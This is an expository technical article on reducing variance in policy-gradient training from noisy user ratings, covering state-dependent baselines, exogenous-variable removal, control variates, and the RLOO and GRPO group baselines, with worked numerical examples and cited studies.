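# State-dependent baselines and exogenous-variable removal for credit assignment from noisy user ratings

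## What a user rating contains and which part the agent causes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, tries actions, receives a numerical reward afterwards and shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. In some systems the reward comes from users, in forms such as a star rating at the end of a conversation, a thumbs-up or a heart. The chat assistant in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), for instance, learns from the heart emoji that users attach to its replies.

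Credit assignment is the task of working out how much of the reward each action caused. User ratings make this hard because they can reflect things the agent did not cause. A user may give two stars because they grade harshly or are annoyed about an unrelated outage. Two families of methods try to subtract such influences before the agent learns from the rating. The first subtracts a baseline, such as the user's usual rating, from the reward. The second, exogenous-variable removal, searches the data for variables that the agent's actions cannot affect and removes the part of the reward they account for.

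### Policy, return, value and policy gradient

A state s is what the agent has to go on when it acts: for a chat assistant, the conversation so far and whatever the system knows about the user. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing, in the form of probabilities:

π(a | s) = the probability of taking action a in state s.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017) trained a translation system on simulated ratings. Each action is the choice of the next word, and the rating arrives only when the whole translation is complete.

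The return is the sum of the rewards from a given step t on:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If a conversation consists of one answer followed by one rating, the return is that rating.

The value of a state is the return that the agent can expect there under its current policy. Write Q(s, a) for the expected return after action a in state s. Then

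V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) Q(s, a).

The advantage of the action, Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better it does than the agent's average behaviour in the same state.

The policy has adjustable parameters θ, which in a neural network are its weights. The policy gradient is the direction in which to change them so that the expected return J rises fastest. For a single action,

∇J = E[G · ∇ log π(a | s)],

where E stands for the average over everything that might happen. The factor ∇ log π(a | s) points in the direction that makes the action just taken more likely, and the return G sets how hard to push. No agent has access to the true average, so it estimates the gradient from the conversations it has actually had. The whole return goes into that estimate, including the parts that have nothing to do with the action.

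### Three questions about the same number

What makes ratings vary, which part of a rating the agent caused, and what the designer wants to reward are separate questions. A large enough set of ratings can partly answer the first. Answering the second requires comparing the user's rating with the one they would have given if the agent had answered differently and all else had stayed the same. The third is a choice for the designer, who may not want to reward flattery even if it causes higher ratings.

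Designers optimize for quite different things. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* recommends a signal that is plentiful, unambiguous and correlated with long-term satisfaction, but acknowledges that the selection often begins with “vibes”. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, where the goal is engagement.

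What a rating contains and which part the agent causes are easiest to confuse where users differ in taste. The benchmark *UXBench Pro* (2026) separates three sources of variation in how people experience a conversation: qualities of the response that do not depend on the user, such as correctness; how well it fits the user's present goals and emotions; and stable differences in what users value or tolerate. These stable differences include both leniency and preferences about the response. A lenient user rates every answer higher, while a user who likes short answers rates the short ones higher, and the agent can write short ones. The agent can therefore earn credit for satisfying a preference, but not for being rated by a lenient user.

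### An example with known parts

Suppose that a user asks one question, gets one answer and gives the rating

R = 3 + X + Z + 0.4A + e.

The four varying parts are independent of one another, and the example ignores the limits of the rating scale, so a rating can be any number.

| Part | Meaning | Values | Variance | Share of total | When the system learns it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | the user's leniency | +1 or −1, equally often | 1.00 | 64.9% | before the answer |
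| Z | an unrelated outage, or none | −0.5 or +0.5, equally often | 0.25 | 16.2% | only after the answer |
| 0.4A | the answer: plain (A = 0) or better (A = 1) | 0 or 0.4, equally often | 0.04 | 2.6% | when the agent chooses |
| e | noise with mean 0 | any number | 0.25 | 16.2% | never |

The variances add up to 1.54, and the agent causes 0.04 of that, or about 2.6%. Its share is small even though the better answer raises the rating by 0.4 stars every time, an improvement most product teams would welcome.

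The noisier the ratings, the more of them are needed to estimate the effect of the better answer. The estimate is the average rating of n better answers minus that of n plain ones. Ratings of the same kind of answer have variance v = 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.5, and the standard error of the difference (its typical error) is √(2v/n). A standard error of 0.1, a quarter of the effect, requires 300 ratings of each answer. If the system has the exact value of X and subtracts it, v falls to 0.5 and 100 ratings of each are enough. Subtracting Z as well lowers v to 0.25 and the requirement to 50. Subtracting Z alone would still leave it at 250, so a small disturbance is hardly worth removing before the large one.

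The value of the state is 4.2 with a lenient user and 2.2 with a strict one, and the advantage is +0.2 for the better answer and −0.2 for the plain one with either user. If a single parameter θ sets the probability of the better answer through the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, then at a probability of one half ∇ log π is +0.5 after a better answer and −0.5 after a plain one. Each conversation therefore gives a policy gradient estimate of +0.5R or −0.5R, which averages +1.7 after a better answer and −1.5 after a plain one. The overall average is 0.1, which is the correct gradient, but single estimates scatter around it with a standard deviation of about 1.7, seventeen times the gradient itself. Subtracting a baseline that is known before the agent acts can reduce this scatter without changing the average.

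### Exogenous variables, endogenous variables and mediators

A variable is endogenous if the agent's actions can affect it, now or later, directly or through other variables. Otherwise it is exogenous. In the example, X, Z and e are exogenous.

Whether a variable is exogenous depends on whether the agent influences it, not on when the system learns its value. The outage Z is exogenous even though the system learns of it only after the answer. A user's patience at the fifth turn of a conversation is endogenous because the agent's first four replies helped shape it, even though the system can observe it before the fifth reply.

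A mediator is an endogenous variable through which an action affects the rating. Suppose the better answer cheers the user up, and cheerful users give more stars. Some of the 0.4 then comes from the change in the user's mood. Mood is still endogenous even if rain, which is exogenous, also affects it. Subtracting mood's whole effect on ratings would remove the effect of the rain, but also credit that the agent earned.

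### Films, hotels and a robot arm

The example assumes that users differ in leniency, that unrelated events affect ratings, and that the parts of a rating are additive. Data on real ratings support each assumption, though the proportions differ.

The Netflix Prize, a public contest to predict film ratings, released more than 100 million dated ratings by 480,189 customers. In *The BellKor Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize*, Koren (2009) starts by predicting each rating as the overall average plus a user effect plus a film effect, much like the formula above. If the average is 3.7 stars, the film tends to get 0.5 more, and the viewer tends to give 0.3 less, the predicted rating is 3.9.

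Differences between squared prediction errors show roughly how much each part matters. According to lecture slides by Althoff (2020), predicting the overall average for everyone gives a root-mean-square error of 1.1296, and the Grand Prize required 0.8563. Koren's best model without any term for individual taste reached 0.9278. By this measure, user and film effects, including their drift over time, account for about 33% of the variance and taste for 10%. A model that just met the Grand Prize threshold would leave the remaining 57% unexplained.

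Only part of that 33% is exogenous for a recommender, because the recommender chooses which film to show, so the film effect corresponds to A in the example. On Althoff's figures, the user's average alone removes about 11% of the variance and the film's average alone about 13%. Even the 11% reflects more than leniency, since viewers choose what they watch and some choose well. An X with 65% of the variance is therefore much larger than the Netflix data suggest.

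Koren also found that a user's leniency changes from day to day. The ratings one person gives on a single day tend to bunch around one value, which he puts down to mood, the influence of one rating on the next, or a different member of the household doing the rating. His model gives each user a separate correction for each day, which he describes as discounting a possible “day-specific good mood”. When he let the film effect stretch or shrink with each user's way of using the scale, the error fell only from 0.9605 to 0.9555, so simply adding the user and film effects is a decent approximation there.

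Weather is the clearest example of a variable like Z. Brandes and Dover (2022), in *Offline Context Affects Online Reviews*, matched 12 years of hotel bookings and reviews with the weather at the guest's home and at the hotel. Guests gave lower ratings when the weather was bad after their stay, which no hotel can control. Reviews were 0.1 points lower on rainy days. The data cover 3 million bookings and 340,000 reviews, according to the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, where Dover works. The effect is small beside the one-star gap that Z makes in the example. It is also not purely an effect of mood, because rainy days brought 6.5% more reviews, and the people whom rain prompts to write may differ from those who write anyway. In the abstract, quoted by Augustin in *Research Design Connections*, Brandes and Dover call their results “consistent with” both a worse mood and more free time, and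 they add that rainy-day reviews were longer but less positive in wording.

Unlike these studies, *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”* (Yu, Aronson and colleagues, 2023) had the same people rate the same thing twice. Ninety crowdworkers watched three-second clips of a robot arm trying to press a button. Half of them judged each clip good or bad, and half rated it from 0 to 10. Nobody told them that the second hundred clips were identical to the first hundred, so the robot did not cause any change in their ratings between the two rounds.

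Workers who rated on an 11-point scale repeated their own rating exactly 25.2% of the time and came within two points of it 77.7% of the time. Workers who judged good or bad repeated their judgment 76.3% of the time. Yu and colleagues conclude that numerical ratings are about as consistent as binary judgments if differences of up to two points count as agreement. That seems fair, but both kinds of agreement often happen by chance. Two random picks on the 11-point scale land within two points of each other 40% of the time, and two random binary judgments agree half the time.

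The noise included shifts in the level of the ratings, which matter more than scatter around a steady level. After correction for multiple tests, 27 of the 45 workers who gave numerical ratings rated an identical second round significantly differently from the first, as did 15 of the 45 who judged good or bad. Differences between workers were even more common. On average, a worker's numerical ratings differed significantly from those of 84.4% of the other workers, compared with 58.1% for binary judgments. A coarser scale hides some of the drift within workers and some of the difference in leniency between them, but not all of either.

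### Chat assistants and coding agents

Evidence on AI assistants is more recent and less complete. In *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025), people who had just used a language model answered interview questions and gave an explicit rating. The ratings were much more lenient than the sentiment in the interviews and only weakly correlated with it. The paper explains this by differences in leniency between users, but that explanation comes from earlier work on rating scales.

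*Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (Ferreira, Tavares and colleagues, 2026) analyzes more than 5,000 rated conversations with an Alexa assistant for cooking and home repairs. Ratings clustered at 1 and 5. Of 39 conversation features, progress through the task correlated most strongly with the rating, at only 0.26. Three annotators read 100 of the transcripts and rated them as they thought the user would. Their ratings correlated at 0.70 with one another and at 0.24 with the users' ratings.

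Some of the gap between 0.70 and 0.24 surely reflects the part of a rating that never appears in the conversation. But the annotators were also stricter than the users (2.7 stars on average against 3.4), and this alone would lower the match because Ferreira and colleagues reduced all ratings to negative or positive before comparing them. These data can't isolate leniency either, since it only becomes visible when the same person rates repeatedly, and 92% of the conversations came from different users.

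Nie and colleagues found that signals from users of Meta's chatbots stayed noisy despite extensive filtering, and they used the preferences of trained annotators as the main reward, with user signals as a supplement. An experiment with simulated noise gives some reason for optimism. Nguyen and colleagues made their artificial ratings coarse, variable and skewed, in amounts fitted to human evaluations. Their translation system, which they trained after subtracting an estimate of the value V from every rating, learned about as well as it did without the noise.

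Comparing satisfaction across products is a poor way to measure how much of the variation in ratings the agent causes, because dissatisfied users tend to leave and the contented ones remain to answer. The survey *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which found only modest differences between chat assistants, has this problem. Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) avoided it in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* by randomly assigning the language model behind a coding agent for each conversation and asking users for one to five stars. Replacing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Sonnet 4 raised satisfaction by 5.86%, and replacing Claude Sonnet 4 with GPT-5 lowered it by 7.83%. Only about 5% of sessions received a rating, and those contained more user messages than the rest, so the figures describe the more engaged users.

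With 150 ratings per model, the 95% confidence interval for the first comparison ran from −3.95% to 11.78%, too wide to tell an improvement from a decline. That width implies a standard deviation of about 35 percentage points for individual ratings. If both comparisons had roughly this spread, the choice of model accounted for 0.7% of the variance in the first and 1.3% in the second. The 2.6% in the example is therefore somewhat high for a choice between two capable models, though a choice between a working fix and a broken one would presumably account for much more of the variance.

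## Baselines computed from the state before the agent acts

A baseline b(s) is a number that the training system computes from the state before the agent acts and later subtracts from the return. It can be as crude as the average rating across all users, or it can be a prediction of how this user will rate an answer to this question. For a single action, the policy gradient estimate changes from G · ∇ log π(a | s) to

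(G − b(s)) · ∇ log π(a | s).

In the rated-answer example, a good baseline cuts the variance of this estimate by a factor of 23 and leaves its average at 0.1.

### Why the expected gradient stays the same

Subtracting the baseline adds the term −b(s) · ∇ log π(a | s) to the estimate, and this term averages to zero in every state. Its average over the actions in state s, leaving out the minus sign, is

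Σₐ π(a | s) · b(s) · ∇ log π(a | s).

1. The baseline is the same number whichever action the agent takes, so it can move in front of the sum: b(s) · Σₐ π(a | s) · ∇ log π(a | s).
2. The gradient of a logarithm is ∇ log π = ∇π / π. The factor π cancels, which leaves b(s) · Σₐ ∇π(a | s).
3. A sum of gradients is the gradient of the sum: b(s) · ∇ Σₐ π(a | s).
4. The probabilities of all the actions add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, and the gradient of a constant is zero: b(s) · ∇1 = 0.

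Statisticians call ∇ log π the score function, and steps 2 to 4 show that it averages to zero over the actions. A policy can make one action more likely only by making others less likely. Suppose the logistic policy gives the better answer with probability 0.8. The score is then +0.2 after a better answer and −0.8 after a plain one, so its average is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.

The result goes back to *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992), which introduced this way of estimating the gradient and named it REINFORCE. Williams showed that any constant baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged, but he found “no basis for choosing among various choices of reinforcement baseline” (quoted in Weaver and Tao, 2001, *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning*).

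Only step 1 restricts the baseline. For language models, Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, state that the baseline may depend on the prompt and even be random, provided that it is independent of the response given the prompt. A baseline that predicts ratings badly therefore leaves more variance in the gradient estimate but introduces no bias.

The baseline may also use information that the policy doesn't receive. Wu, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2018), in *Variance Reduction for Policy Gradient with Action-Dependent Factorized Baselines*, trained a simulated robot to push a peg into a hole it could not see, and gave the hole's position only to the baseline. The robot learned faster than it did with a baseline that lacked this information. A system that learns from ratings could likewise give the user's leniency only to the baseline, subtracting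 X without revealing to the assistant that the user is lenient.

In a conversation with several replies, each reply has its own term in the gradient and its own baseline. The baseline for the fifth reply can include the user's patience at the fifth turn. The first four replies still keep their credit for that patience, because their baselines are computed before the fifth turn. Subtracting the fifth turn's baseline from all five terms would break the condition for the first four. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a related rule, the causality trick, which drops from each action's term the rewards that came before the action. The action cannot have affected those rewards, so dropping them also reduces variance without changing the expected gradient.

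### The example with three baselines

When the better answer has probability 0.5, the score is +0.5 or −0.5 and its square is always 0.25. The variance of the gradient estimate is therefore

0.25 × E[(R − b)²] − 0.1².

| Baseline | Expected gradient | E[(R − b)²] | Variance | Conversations for a standard error of 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.1 | 11.78 | 2.935 | 4,696 |
| average rating, 3.2 | 0.1 | 1.54 | 0.375 | 600 |
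| state value, 3.2 + X | 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.125 | 200 |

A standard error of 0.025 is a quarter of the gradient. The 600 and 200 conversations match the 300 and 100 ratings of each answer in the previous section.

Most of the variance in the top row comes from the rating scale. Ratings average 3.2 rather than zero, so almost every rating pushes the policy towards whatever answer the agent gave, and this accounts for 2.56 of the 2.935. Recording the same opinions on a scale from −2 to +2 instead of 1 to 5 would remove nearly all of this 2.56. Leniency adds 0.25 in the same way, because an extra star from a lenient user reinforces a plain answer as much as a better one.

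The remaining 0.125 comes equally from the outage Z and the noise e, and no baseline computed before the action can remove it. Given the state and the action, the rating differs from its expected value by Z + e, which averages zero whatever the system knew beforehand, so the system can't tell in advance whether to subtract more or less. To reduce its effect, the system can average over more conversations or use information that arrives after the answer, as a later section describes.

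### The variance-minimising baseline

For a given state, the variance is a quadratic function of the baseline, and setting its derivative to zero gives the minimum:

b*(s) = E[‖∇ log π(a | s)‖² · Q(s, a)] / E[‖∇ log π(a | s)‖²].

Here ‖·‖² is the squared length of a vector, and the averages run over the agent's actions. The formula gives an average of the expected returns in which an action counts for more if it pulls harder on the parameters. With two actions it reduces to a rule that Weaver and Tao credit to Dayan (1990):

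b* = π(a₀) Q(a₁) + π(a₁) Q(a₀).

The optimal baseline weights each action's expected return by the probability of the other action. When both actions have probability 0.5, it equals the state value, which is why 3.2 + X is optimal in the example. Suppose the better answer has probability 0.9 and the user is lenient. The expected ratings are 4.4 and 4.0, so the state value is 4.36 and the optimal baseline is 4.04. The variance is 0.045 with the optimal baseline and 0.054 with the state value, about 20% more.

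Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter (2001), in *Variance Reduction Techniques for Gradient Estimates in Reinforcement Learning*, derived the optimal state-dependent baseline and showed that any other one increases the variance of the gradient estimate by its weighted squared distance from the optimum. In the example, the weight is 0.25 and the optimal variance is 0.125. The flat average of 3.2 differs from the optimal baseline by one star for every user, so its variance is 0.125 + 0.25 × 1² = 0.375, as shown in the table.

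Summaries of this early work often oversimplify it. Weaver and Tao proved that the best constant baseline approaches the long-run average reward, but only as the run grows long and the discount approaches 1. In their three-state test system, this baseline was about 0.6 times the average reward with a discount of 0.4 and very close to the average with 0.99. *Shrinking the Variance* (2025) gives the average return as the optimum but omits these conditions. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) calls the state value the variance-minimising baseline, which is true only when the squared length of the score is uncorrelated with the expected return.

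Designers still mostly use the state value because it requires only a prediction of the return. The optimal baseline requires the squared length of the gradient for each action, which takes a lot of computation in a large neural network. Wu and colleagues say that the optimal state baseline is rarely used, and cite computational and conceptual benefits of the state value. *KL for a KL* (2026), which trains one language model to imitate another, derives the optimal baseline but then also uses the state value. *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline* (2025) derives the optimal baseline for language models separately for each prompt.

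### From a learned value to the advantage

The system does not have V(s), so it trains a second model, V̂(s), to predict the return from the state with the smallest squared error. The best prediction in this sense is the average return in that state, which is the value. If V̂ is accurate, what remains after subtraction averages to the advantage:

E[G − V(s) | s, a] = Q(s, a) − V(s).

In the example, subtracting the strict user's value of 2.2 from their three-star rating gives +0.8, which makes the answer more likely. Subtracting the lenient user's value of 4.2 from their four-star rating gives −0.2, which makes the answer less likely.

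A system can also use V̂ to avoid waiting for the full return. It replaces the rewards still to come with a prediction from the next state s′, which gives the temporal-difference error

δ = r + γV̂(s′) − V̂(s).

If V̂ is exact, δ also averages to the advantage. In a conversation with one rating at the end and no discount, δ for any reply before the last is the change in the predicted rating from that turn to the next. If the prediction falls from 4.2 to 3.5 after the third reply, that reply gets −0.7. Part of the fall may come from something the user mentions in the next message, such as the outage, but that part averages out over many conversations if the reply did not cause it.

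Errors in V̂ matter much more in this second role. Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues point out in *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) that an estimate built on the full return is unbiased however wrong V̂ is. But an estimate that substitutes V̂ for future rewards is biased unless V̂ is exact. Practical systems often mix the two kinds of estimate and tune the mixture, accepting some bias to reduce variance.

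### Baselines as control variates

Baselines are a case of a general technique from statistics. Suppose that Y is an estimate and C is another quantity that correlates with Y and has a known mean μ. The corrected estimate

Y − c(C − μ)

has the same mean as Y for any fixed coefficient c. Its variance is Var(Y) − 2c Cov(Y, C) + c² Var(C), which is smallest at

c* = Cov(Y, C) / Var(C).

The variance at that coefficient is (1 − ρ²) Var(Y), where ρ is the correlation between Y and C. A control variate with a correlation of 0.5 removes 25% of the variance, and one with a correlation of 0.9 removes 81%.

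Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter (2004) treat both baselines and actor-critic methods, which learn a value function alongside the policy, as additive control variates. For a constant baseline, the control variate C is the score, whose mean is zero by the proof above, and the baseline is its coefficient. In the example, the covariance of Y = R · ∇ log π with the score is 0.8, and the variance of the score is 0.25, so the best coefficient is 0.8 / 0.25 = 3.2, the average rating. The squared correlation is 0.872, so this baseline reduces the variance from 2.935 to 2.935 × (1 − 0.872), which is 0.375 up to rounding. A state-dependent baseline lets the coefficient vary by state.

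The size of the coefficient matters when a predictor is poor. Suppose the system has only a guess at the user's leniency X, equal to X plus an independent error with variance 2. Subtracting the full guess as well as 3.2 raises the variance of the gradient estimate from 0.375 to 0.625. Subtracting a third of the guess, the optimal amount, lowers the variance to 0.292 instead. A value model trained by least squares on enough data learns to shrink a noisy predictor in this way, but a hand-written rule such as "subtract the user's last rating" does not. A later section covers how experimenters apply the same formula to users' behaviour from before an experiment.

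### Baselines that depend on the action

A baseline that also predicts the effect of the action might seem even better, since it would leave less scatter. But b(s, a) cannot move in front of the sum in step 1, and the term no longer averages to zero. What the subtraction removes on average is

Σₐ b(s, a) ∇π(a | s) = ∇ Eₐ[b(s, a)],

where b stays fixed and only the probabilities change. The system must add this back:

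(G − b(s, a)) · ∇ log π(a | s) + ∇ Eₐ[b(s, a)].

In the example, the best possible prediction of the rating is b = 3 + X + 0.4A. Subtracting this baseline from the rating leaves Z + e, which averages zero after either answer, so without the correction the expected gradient is zero and the agent learns nothing. The correction is the derivative of 3 + X + 0.4p, where p is the probability of the better answer. For the logistic policy, this is 0.4p(1 − p), or 0.1 at p = 0.5. Adding it back restores the whole gradient, and the variance is then 0.125, the same as with the simpler baseline 3.2 + X.

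Wu and colleagues found that when a policy chooses the components of an action independently given the state, the baseline for one component can depend on all the others without a correction. If an assistant independently chose the text of an answer and a picture to go with it, the baseline for the text could take the picture into account. This does not apply to the words within an answer, because each depends on the words before it.

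One test of the factorized baseline used a synthetic task in which the agent had to match a fixed list of numbers. With 12 numbers, the factorized baseline and an ordinary one both needed 45.6 iterations. With 100 numbers, the factorized baseline needed 136 iterations against 150, and with 2,000 it needed 595.5 against 671.5, or about 11% fewer. Each figure is an average over five runs. The factorized baseline also did consistently better on simulated walking and on opening a door with a five-fingered hand.

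Several other groups reported larger gains from baselines that depended on the whole action. To find out how large the gains could be, Tucker and colleagues split the variance of the gradient estimate into three parts, which come from the states visited, the action the policy samples in each state, and everything that happens after the action. The baseline affects only the part from action sampling. An ideal state-dependent baseline removes much of that part, and an ideal action-dependent baseline removes the rest.

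On a simulated point mass, the rest was small compared with the variance from later events. The same held for a simulated humanoid with full returns. With a mixed estimate that relied partly on V̂, an ideal action-dependent baseline would have helped, but a learned one did no better than a learned state-dependent baseline, and both fell far short of the ideal.

Tucker and colleagues then read the code behind three of the earlier papers to find the source of their gains. The implementation of Q-Prop, one of the action-dependent methods, rescaled the main term but not the correction, which introduced a bias. Without that bias, Q-Prop performed about as well as the standard method it had appeared to beat. A second group had reported variance reductions of up to six orders of magnitude, which Tucker and colleagues traced to a poorly trained value function. An ordinary state-dependent baseline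 reduced the variance by a comparable amount. That group had also fitted its baseline to the same batch of data it used for the policy update, so a flexible enough model could memorise each return and reduce the learning signal to zero. The third paper's continuous-control code contained errors, and correcting them removed the improvement.

Wu and colleagues' code was not available at the time, so the review neither confirms nor refutes their 11%. Tucker and colleagues gained more by improving the value function itself. Returns shrink towards the end of an episode because little time remains to earn reward, and a value function that accounted for the time left beat the alternatives in every environment they tried. *Shrinking the Variance* later summed this up as growing agreement that careful design is better than complexity.

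That seems right for ratings too. In the example, the state-dependent baseline has already removed all the variance from sampling the action, and a better estimate of leniency would help far more than a model of how each answer changes the rating. Tucker and colleagues expect exceptions where a single action has a large effect on the return. A coding agent that might delete a user's files could be an exception.

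### Equal variance, different policies

Baselines were introduced to reduce variance, but variance reduction does not fully explain their effect. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) separates it from other effects by using the fact that the variance is a quadratic function of the baseline. If b* minimises the variance, then b* + ε and b* − ε give the same variance and the same expected gradient, so any difference in what the agent learns with them must have another cause.

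Their first test was a bandit, a problem with a single state in which the agent repeatedly chooses among a few actions. The three actions gave rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and the starting policy chose the best one about 0.6% of the time. The agent learned by natural policy gradient, which rescales each update to account for how the parameters affect the action probabilities. Here the method changes the sampled action's parameter in proportion to (r − b) / π(a), so rare actions receive very large updates.

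With ε = 1/2, all 15 runs with the higher baseline reached the best action. With the lower baseline, the policy settled quickly, and in some runs it settled on the action with a reward of 0.7. Some runs with b* also settled on that action, although b* has the lowest variance of all.

The sign of r − b explains the difference. When the baseline is low, r − b is positive for most rewards, so the agent becomes more likely to repeat the action it just took, which Chung and colleagues call committal behaviour. A high baseline makes r − b negative for most rewards, and the agent keeps trying other actions. The ratings example without a baseline is committal, because a three-star rating for a plain answer still makes plain answers more likely. With 3.2 subtracted from each rating, a typical plain answer makes them less likely.

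Chung and colleagues also proved that, in a two-action bandit with rewards of 1 and 0, natural policy gradient with the baseline b* + ε converges in probability to the better action if ε lies between −1 and 1. If ε is below −1, the agent has a positive probability of choosing the worse action forever. If ε is 1 or more, the convergence guarantee is weaker, but that probability is zero, even though the variance is the same as for −ε. They also constructed a three-action bandit in which the variance-minimising baseline can lead to the wrong action, while a baseline with higher variance leads to the right one with probability 1. This higher-variance baseline lies between the best and second-best rewards, so choosing it requires knowledge that a real system lacks.

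Averaged over 50 runs, the pattern held in a small four-room maze with goals worth 0.3, 0.6 and 1. Low baselines made the policy settle early, and with ε = −1 the agent got stuck on a policy that reached no goal. With higher baselines the agent earned more reward, but its policy did not fully converge to the best route.

These results give another reason to prefer the state value to b*. As a policy improves, the value usually rises above b*, as it did in the example at probability 0.9. Using this higher baseline adds variance but favors exploration.

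Mei, Chung and colleagues (2022) proved in *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* that, without a baseline, natural policy gradient has a positive probability of settling permanently on a wrong action, even when rewards contain no noise. With the state value as the baseline and a suitable learning rate, it converges to the best policy with probability 1, and the expected shortfall in reward after t steps shrinks in proportion to 1/t. The variance of the updates is unbounded in both cases, so lower variance cannot explain the improvement.

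They explain this by considering a run of bad luck in which the agent samples the same inferior action t times in a row. Without a baseline, the probability of all other actions shrinks exponentially, fast enough that the agent may never try them again. With the state value as the baseline, the advantage of the repeated action approaches zero as its probability approaches 1, because the value of the state approaches the value of that action. The updates therefore shrink, and the probability of the other actions falls no faster than 1/t, which is slow enough that the agent is certain to try them again eventually.

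Convergence to the best action can take a long time. In one simulation with 20 actions and very noisy rewards, the policy started with a probability of 0.88 on an action worth 0.95 and took about eight million steps to move to the best action, worth 0.97. The proof also assumes that the system knows the true state values. The failures concern natural policy gradient. For ordinary policy gradient, Chung and colleagues proved convergence to the better action in the two-action bandit, but they found that a low baseline can still keep the policy near the worse action for a long time.

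So these theorems do not show that a chat assistant trained with a slightly low baseline will get stuck, but they do weaken the case for ranking baselines by variance alone. That habit persists in recent work on language models, where *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline* and *KL for a KL* both derive their optimal baselines by minimising variance.

### Ratings of answers from an older policy

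The proof that a baseline introduces no bias assumes that the answers came from the policy being trained. In practice they often come from a slightly older copy, or from separate software that computes slightly different probabilities. The standard remedy is to multiply each term by the importance ratio, which is the probability of the answer under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced it. With exact ratios the proof still holds. But very large ratios make learning unstable, so many systems cap them. Han and Hu show that with capped ratios, adding a constant to every reward changes the expected gradient.

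Suppose the older policy gave the better answer with probability 0.5 and the current one gives it with probability 0.8. The better answer has a ratio of 1.6 and a score of +0.2, and the plain answer has a ratio of 0.4 and a score of −0.8. The average of ratio times score is 0.5 × 1.6 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0. If the system caps the ratios at 1.2, the average becomes −0.04, and each star added to the baseline adds 0.04 to the expected gradient.

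The correct gradient at this point is 0.064. With the cap and no baseline, the expected gradient is −0.072, so training makes the better answer less likely. With a baseline of 3.2, the expected gradient is 0.056, which has the right sign and nearly the right size. With a baseline of 5, it is 0.128, twice what it should be.

Han and Hu instead propose estimating the covariance between the reward and the ratio-weighted score. This covariance does not change when all ratings rise or fall by the same amount, and in this example it is 0.056, the same value as with the average rating as baseline. They also propose centring the weighted scores rather than the rewards, by subtracting the scores' mean of −0.04, so that a constant shift in the ratings has no effect on average.

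## Baselines computed from several answers to the same request

A value model V̂ takes a lot of computation because it is usually about as large as the language model it helps to train. It also has to predict the score after every token (a word or part of a word), although the score arrives only at the end of the answer. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which trained a language model on maths questions, gives these two reasons for not using a value model. Instead, it samples a group of answers to the same question, scores them all and uses the group's average score as the baseline. According to *Shrinking the Variance*, methods of this kind now dominate training on tasks with checkable answers.

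### Leaving an answer out of its own baseline

Suppose the policy produces k answers to one request, with ratings R₁ to Rₖ. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) compares each rating with the average of the others:

Aᵢ = Rᵢ − (1 / (k − 1)) Σⱼ≠ᵢ Rⱼ.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method that *DeepSeekMath* introduced, compares each rating with the average of the whole group, m, and divides by the group's standard deviation, σ:

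Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − m) / σ.

RLOO is unbiased. The policy samples the answers independently, so the ratings of the other answers do not depend on answer i, and the proof in the previous section applies. GRPO is biased, because both m and σ include answer i's own rating.

Including Rᵢ in m does little harm. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that Rᵢ − m is the leave-one-out advantage times (k − 1)/k. With four answers, every update is three quarters of its proper size, and a higher learning rate makes up for that. The factor would matter if users rated different numbers of answers, since it would be one half for a user who rated two and three quarters for a user who rated four.

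A lenient user might rate four answers 4, 3, 3 and 2 stars, while a harsh user rates the same answers 2, 1, 1 and 0. Both sets of ratings give leave-one-out advantages of 1.33, 0, 0 and −1.33. For the best answer, subtracting the mean of the other three ratings gives 4 − 8/3 for the lenient user and 2 − 2/3 for the harsh one, so the system does not have to estimate how lenient either user is.

In the rated-answer example, the outage Z also cancels if one user rates all four answers in one sitting, because it shifts all four ratings by the same amount. No baseline computed before the answer can cancel Z. The gradient estimate from four such ratings has a variance of 0.0225. With four conversations with different users, the variance would be 0.0313, even if the system subtracted the exact state value 3.2 + X from each rating.

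This advantage depends on two assumptions. The first is that leniency adds the same amount to every rating, which fails at the ends of a real scale. A very lenient user may give all four answers five stars, which makes every advantage zero. The second is that the user rates each answer independently of the others. If a good answer makes the other three look worse, it lowers its own baseline and gets too much credit. Suppose each better answer lowers the rating of every other answer in the group by 0.1 stars. RLOO then credits the better answer with 0.5 stars more than a plain one instead of 0.4. This is a realistic worry because Koren suggested that one film rating influences the next.

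### Dividing by the spread

GRPO's division by σ does more damage. The ratings 4, 3, 3 and 2 have a standard deviation of 0.71, and the ratings 3.1, 3.0, 3.0 and 2.9 have a standard deviation of 0.071. Dividing by σ gives both groups the same advantages: 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. If the four answers in the second group are equally good and differ only in wording, the gaps of 0.1 are noise, but GRPO still pushes the model towards the wording of the answer that happened to be rated highest, as strongly as if the best and worst answers were two stars apart.

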